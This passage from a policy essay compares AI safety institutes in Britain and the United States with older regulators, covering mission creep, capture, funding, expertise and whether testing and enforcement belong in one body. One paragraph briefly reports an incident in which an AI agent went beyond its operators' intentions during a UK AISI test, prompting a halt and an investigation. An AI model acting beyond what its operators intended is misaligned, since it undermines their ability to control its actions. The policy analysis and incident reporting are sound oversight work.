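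More specific claims hold up better. An agency tends to do worse when it has to help and restrain the same firms. Work that outsiders can count tends to displace other work. Adding duties without adding money makes an agency worse at its existing ones. Specialists also have less reason to train if a minister may soon remove their subject from the agency's remit, though the support for that claim is mostly theoretical. An observer could look for each of these causes in an AI institute.

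Some of those causes are present at AI institutes. The American center has to promote the companies whose models it tests. Anyone in government can check whether staff tested a model before its release, while research on how people might lose control of AI systems could go years without a measurable result. A minister who wants visible results will therefore tend to favor the tests.

But one old cause, inattention, is missing, at least for now. Bernstein thought regulatory commissions declined because the public lost interest, and the FSA's directors paid little attention to bank soundness while markets were calm. AI gets a great deal of attention, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry in October, after a week of whistleblower testimony and resignations by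 safety experts.

Attention also brings new tasks. On November 30, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. The announcement gave no figure for the standards work. It mentioned £500 million from the Budget, but that money also has to pay for cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

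### How the institutes differ from older agencies

Neither AI institute can delay a model's release, whereas the FDA can keep a drug off the market. The lessons from the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board therefore apply less strongly to AI institutes. Railroads, truckers and airlines valued those agencies for keeping out competitors, and an AI institute has no licenses to give. A company might still want a favorable test result, and an unfavorable one could lead other officials to act, as in the battery-additive dispute.

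However, AI institutes' lack of power makes mission creep more of a concern. Tobacco companies could challenge the FDA in court, but nobody is likely to sue over a research paper or a test that a company agreed to, so ministers and legislators would have to notice the creep themselves.

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, control access to the most advanced models. This strengthens the lesson about agencies that depend on one industry for information. A bank examiner can demand to see the books, but in 2024 the British institute could not get access to some developers' models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. A company that dislikes a report can stop sharing its models instead of lobbying. There is no evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, but the staff of both must be aware of the risk.

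Several countries have AI institutes, so they could use Laffont and Martimort's remedy of having a second body watch the same firm. If two institutes tested the same model and one was consistently more lenient, outsiders could detect the difference, as researchers did with state and federal bank examiners. But this requires every institute to receive the model, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to prevent that.

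AI is also a general-purpose technology, which weakens the case for limiting an institute to one or two harms. The same model can help someone write malware or plan an experiment with a virus. Much of the testing is the same for both, such as arranging access, running thousands of trials and trying to defeat the model's safeguards. But judging the results takes different specialists for each harm, so an institute with about 100 technical staff can still take on more harms than it can staff. Mission creep is hard to recognize when almost every social problem involves AI in some way.

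The British government's answer is to divide the work between the AI Security Institute and existing regulators. When asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan gave the same view in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and described the institute's role as building evidence about the risks. For example, the institute studies a model, and the medicines regulator deals with its use in a hospital.

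That is sensible if the regulators can afford it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports on an earlier government's £10 million fund to improve regulators' knowledge of AI. Members of Parliament calculated that if 14 regulators shared the fund equally, each would get about £714,000. That is 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain.

A statute that specified particular tests would soon be out of date because AI capabilities are changing so quickly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become about five times longer in a year and about 4,000 times longer in five years.

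Fast change also complicates the lesson about expertise. In the earlier example, a specialist with a secure remit gained $40,000 a year for five years from training that cost $100,000. If the knowledge loses half its value every year, the training returns only $77,500, even with a secure remit. Lasting knowledge would have the same expected return if there were a 50% chance each year that the government removed the subject from the remit. With both problems together, the expected return falls to about $53,000. A stable remit therefore still helps, but it may not be enough to make the training worthwhile. Breadth may help too, because specialists can change subjects within the institute when their own becomes less important.

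Finally, AI companies pay far more than governments do. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a secure government career encourages officials to become experts only if they value their influence over policy more than the extra pay they could get elsewhere. An expert on fishing quotas may do so, but someone who could work at OpenAI is much less likely to. AI specialists are also usually trained before they join. The lesson about secure careers therefore applies less to AI institutes, and the lesson about giving experts discretion applies more, because interesting and influential work is most of what an institute can offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries.

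The pay gap also makes officials' future jobs a bigger worry, because the best-paying employers are the companies they test. A dispute about another British body, the public research funder ARIA, shows the difficulty. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining ARIA's chair. In her letter, included in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest". The letter does not show that any ARIA decision favored Anthropic, so it is far from proof of capture.

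### What the FDA's example suggests

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now, 2024) emphasizes the FDA's control over which drugs reach the market. A company can't sell a new drug without approval, so it has to produce evidence that the drug is safe and works. Over time, this requirement helped create a field of knowledge about testing medicines.

The FDA's divisions give this argument some support. Most food needs no approval before sale, and companies can judge many ingredients safe without telling the agency. The FDA's food program has long been weaker than its drug program, although lack of money would explain this equally well. By AI Now's reasoning, an institute's knowledge will depend more on whether it can require evidence than on how many subjects it covers.

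The analogy has a serious weakness because a drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, while companies often revise AI models and customers find uses that nobody planned. It would be hard to decide whether a general-purpose model "works", or to repeat a long approval process for every version. A narrower rule, such as requiring evidence that a model will not help people make biological weapons, would be more practical.

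The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that Britain's AI institute should have a wider role. It pointed out that testing a model in isolation cannot establish that products built with it are safe. It wanted the AI institute to be part of a larger system of regulation, with legal rights to information and someone able to block an unsafe release.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives examples of harms that laboratory tests would mostly miss, such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities or flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but no single body coordinates their work. It also thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organizations that use their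 systems. The committee wants a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

The Ada Lovelace Institute was right that somebody should study AI in use, but UK AISI is probably the wrong body to do most of that work. A researcher who studies hiring software needs to know employment law and how managers make decisions, and gains little from early access to unreleased models. If UK AISI took on this work with its current staff, it would have fewer people for the tests that require this access. A coordinating body could use UK AISI's results without taking its specialists.

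### A separate regulator or one combined body

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a statutory regulator for the most advanced models, separate from UK AISI. It had found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. The committee also thought that ministers who answer to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts.

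These are reasons to create legal powers, which ministers could give to the institute. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier government promise to put the institute on a statutory footing and introduce binding rules for the most powerful models. However, ministers wanted the statutory footing to strengthen voluntary collaboration, so it might not have let the institute compel anyone. By October 2025 the government had become more cautious. Asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister Baroness Lloyd described its work as scientific research into the most serious risks.

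One reason for a separate regulator is that companies may share more with scientists who can't punish them. The committee wants to protect this voluntary cooperation. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots have been able since 1976 to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licenses. NASA removes their names before passing on the information.

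This precedent is weaker than it looks, because removing names would hardly hide which of five AI companies a report was about. If a regulator had an automatic right to the institute's results, companies would soon treat the two as one body, but without that right the regulator would have to repeat the tests.

A better reason for separation comes from the incident in which an AI agent went beyond its operators' intentions during one of UK AISI's own tests. According to Narayan, the institute stopped the relevant work and investigated. That was a good response, but Britain may soon have binding rules on containing such agents, and a combined body would have to enforce them against itself.

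The case for having one body both test models and enforce rules depends mainly on expertise. Few people can test advanced models well, and a new regulator would compete with the institute for them. Testers also learn what a rule should require, and an enforcer without technical staff may misunderstand or ignore their findings. In the battery-additive dispute, the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint even though the National Bureau of Standards had shown that the product was useless.

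The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission is a reason to take the job of promoting AI away from the American center. It doesn't show whether the same agency should do both testing and enforcement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still does safety research as well as licensing and inspection.

On balance, a small separate enforcer seems the better choice for Britain. It could employ mainly lawyers and inspectors, commission tests from the institute, and publish its reasons whenever it rejected the institute's advice. But the number of bodies matters less than whether any of them has the legal powers, since two bodies that both depend on goodwill would be no improvement on one.

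Burnham has suggested a way to give outsiders a closer view without settling this question. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. The American framework's resident examiners would do something similar. People who work in a company every day see more than occasional visitors, but they may become too sympathetic to it. Rotating them would help, as it did with bank examiners. They would also need the right to report what they found. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

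### The bill for the American center

The House bill to write the American center into law would also change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, as Roll Call reported in June 2026.

Money is the most obvious problem. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what the center could receive in fiscal 2026 but less than a quarter of what IFP thinks it needs. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thought this was too little for the center's responsibilities, but he withdrew his amendment for $100 million, conceding that nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the bill's cap on technical experts.

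The same committee showed how easily tasks accumulate. On the day it approved the bill, it approved others that would have NIST run a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems, support research on the origin of digital content, and set up a pilot program on documenting AI models. Each task may be worthwhile, and the center might not have to do any of them. But NIST, the center's parent agency, would have to divide its attention among them and the center, and its head was also running the center in November.

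Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft bill that would establish the center in statute and limit many state AI laws. When an acting director stopped most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work, states could still enforce much of the same law. If Congress limited state AI laws and a later administration then weakened the center, fewer bodies could fill the gap.

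Committee approval is an early step, since both chambers must pass a bill before the president can sign it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), so a new bill could have a different budget and duties.

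### Work that does not depend on the leading developers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading AI companies, mainly because it can no longer rely on early access to new models. They propose that it support Britain's private AI testing firms, partly through Inspect, its free evaluation software, which other national institutes already use. The institute would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. They also propose more research in neglected areas, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

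Much of this work could continue even if a company or a foreign government cut off access. The work would also bring the institute new supporters, including testing firms and operators of power stations and hospitals, much like the varied groups that defended the National Bureau of Standards.

But the plan would add a promotional function. The conflict would be milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the institute would promote firms that test AI, not firms that build it. It could still become reluctant to criticize testing firms it had helped establish. Those firms may have their own conflict if AI developers pay them, as banks paid the rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before 2008. Leaving certification to another body reduces the institute's conflict but not the testing firms'.

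Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff and advise it not to become a research funder. It already funds some research through its Alignment Project, so following their advice requires ministers to decide what the institute should stop doing as well as what it should start.

### Comparing the design choices

Lawmakers can protect an institute's work in several ways without settling on one ideal breadth.

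| Design choice | What it protects | What it costs | Relevant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed mandate with scheduled review | Subjects that a minister might quietly drop | The list becomes outdated, and each review attracts lobbying | Bias at UK AISI |
| Money tied to each new task | Existing work | Delay in emergencies, and more power for those who write budgets | FDA duties added without funds |
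| Separate divisions | Work that leaders tend to neglect | Duplicate staff and weaker coordination | The FDA's tobacco center |
| Duty to publish | Findings that officials or companies dislike | Some cooperation, and staff time spent removing dangerous details | The American center's missing reports |
| Separate enforcer | The institute's research role, and outside scrutiny of its own tests | Slower decisions and competition for experts | The Federal Trade Commission and battery additives |

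A listed mandate works best if it names kinds of harm and leaves the methods to a yearly plan. At the rate the institute measured, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 28 times longer between reviews, even if reviews took place every two years. The list should also specify who takes over any subject that ministers remove. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records that when Kyle took bias out of the institute's work, he relied on his department's other programs, such as a "fairness innovation challenge". This rule would have required ministers to name who would take over that work when they abolished the department.

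Tying money to tasks would force ministers to acknowledge what an instruction costs. They can do this when they choose to, as in Narayan's September statement, which allocated £115 million to two new programs, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents. But detailed budgets also make it easier to stop unwelcome research, as the CDC learned in 1996. A small reserve that the director can spend freely would reduce this risk and let staff respond to an emergency before new money arrives.

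Separate divisions suit large agencies better than AI institutes. The FDA's tobacco center has its own fees and managers, but an AI institute that split 100 technical staff into five divisions would have 20 in each, and a few resignations could cripple a division. Reserving part of the budget for long-term work, as Congress once did with 15% of the EPA's research money, would protect research on loss of control with less disruption.

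A duty to publish has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The public saw the British directors' warning of November 2026 because Burnham asked for it to be published, and a less sympathetic prime minister might not have. Parliament can't rely on informal contact either. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed after almost two months. The law could require an institute to list every evaluation it completes, publish a summary within a fixed period and give a reason for anything it withholds.

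Companies might respond by refusing to share unreleased models, and an institute without legal powers could not compel them to. The duty should therefore start with the list of completed evaluations, which reveals little that a company could reasonably want to hide. Lawmakers could add the summaries once an institute, or a separate enforcer, has a legal right to access the models.
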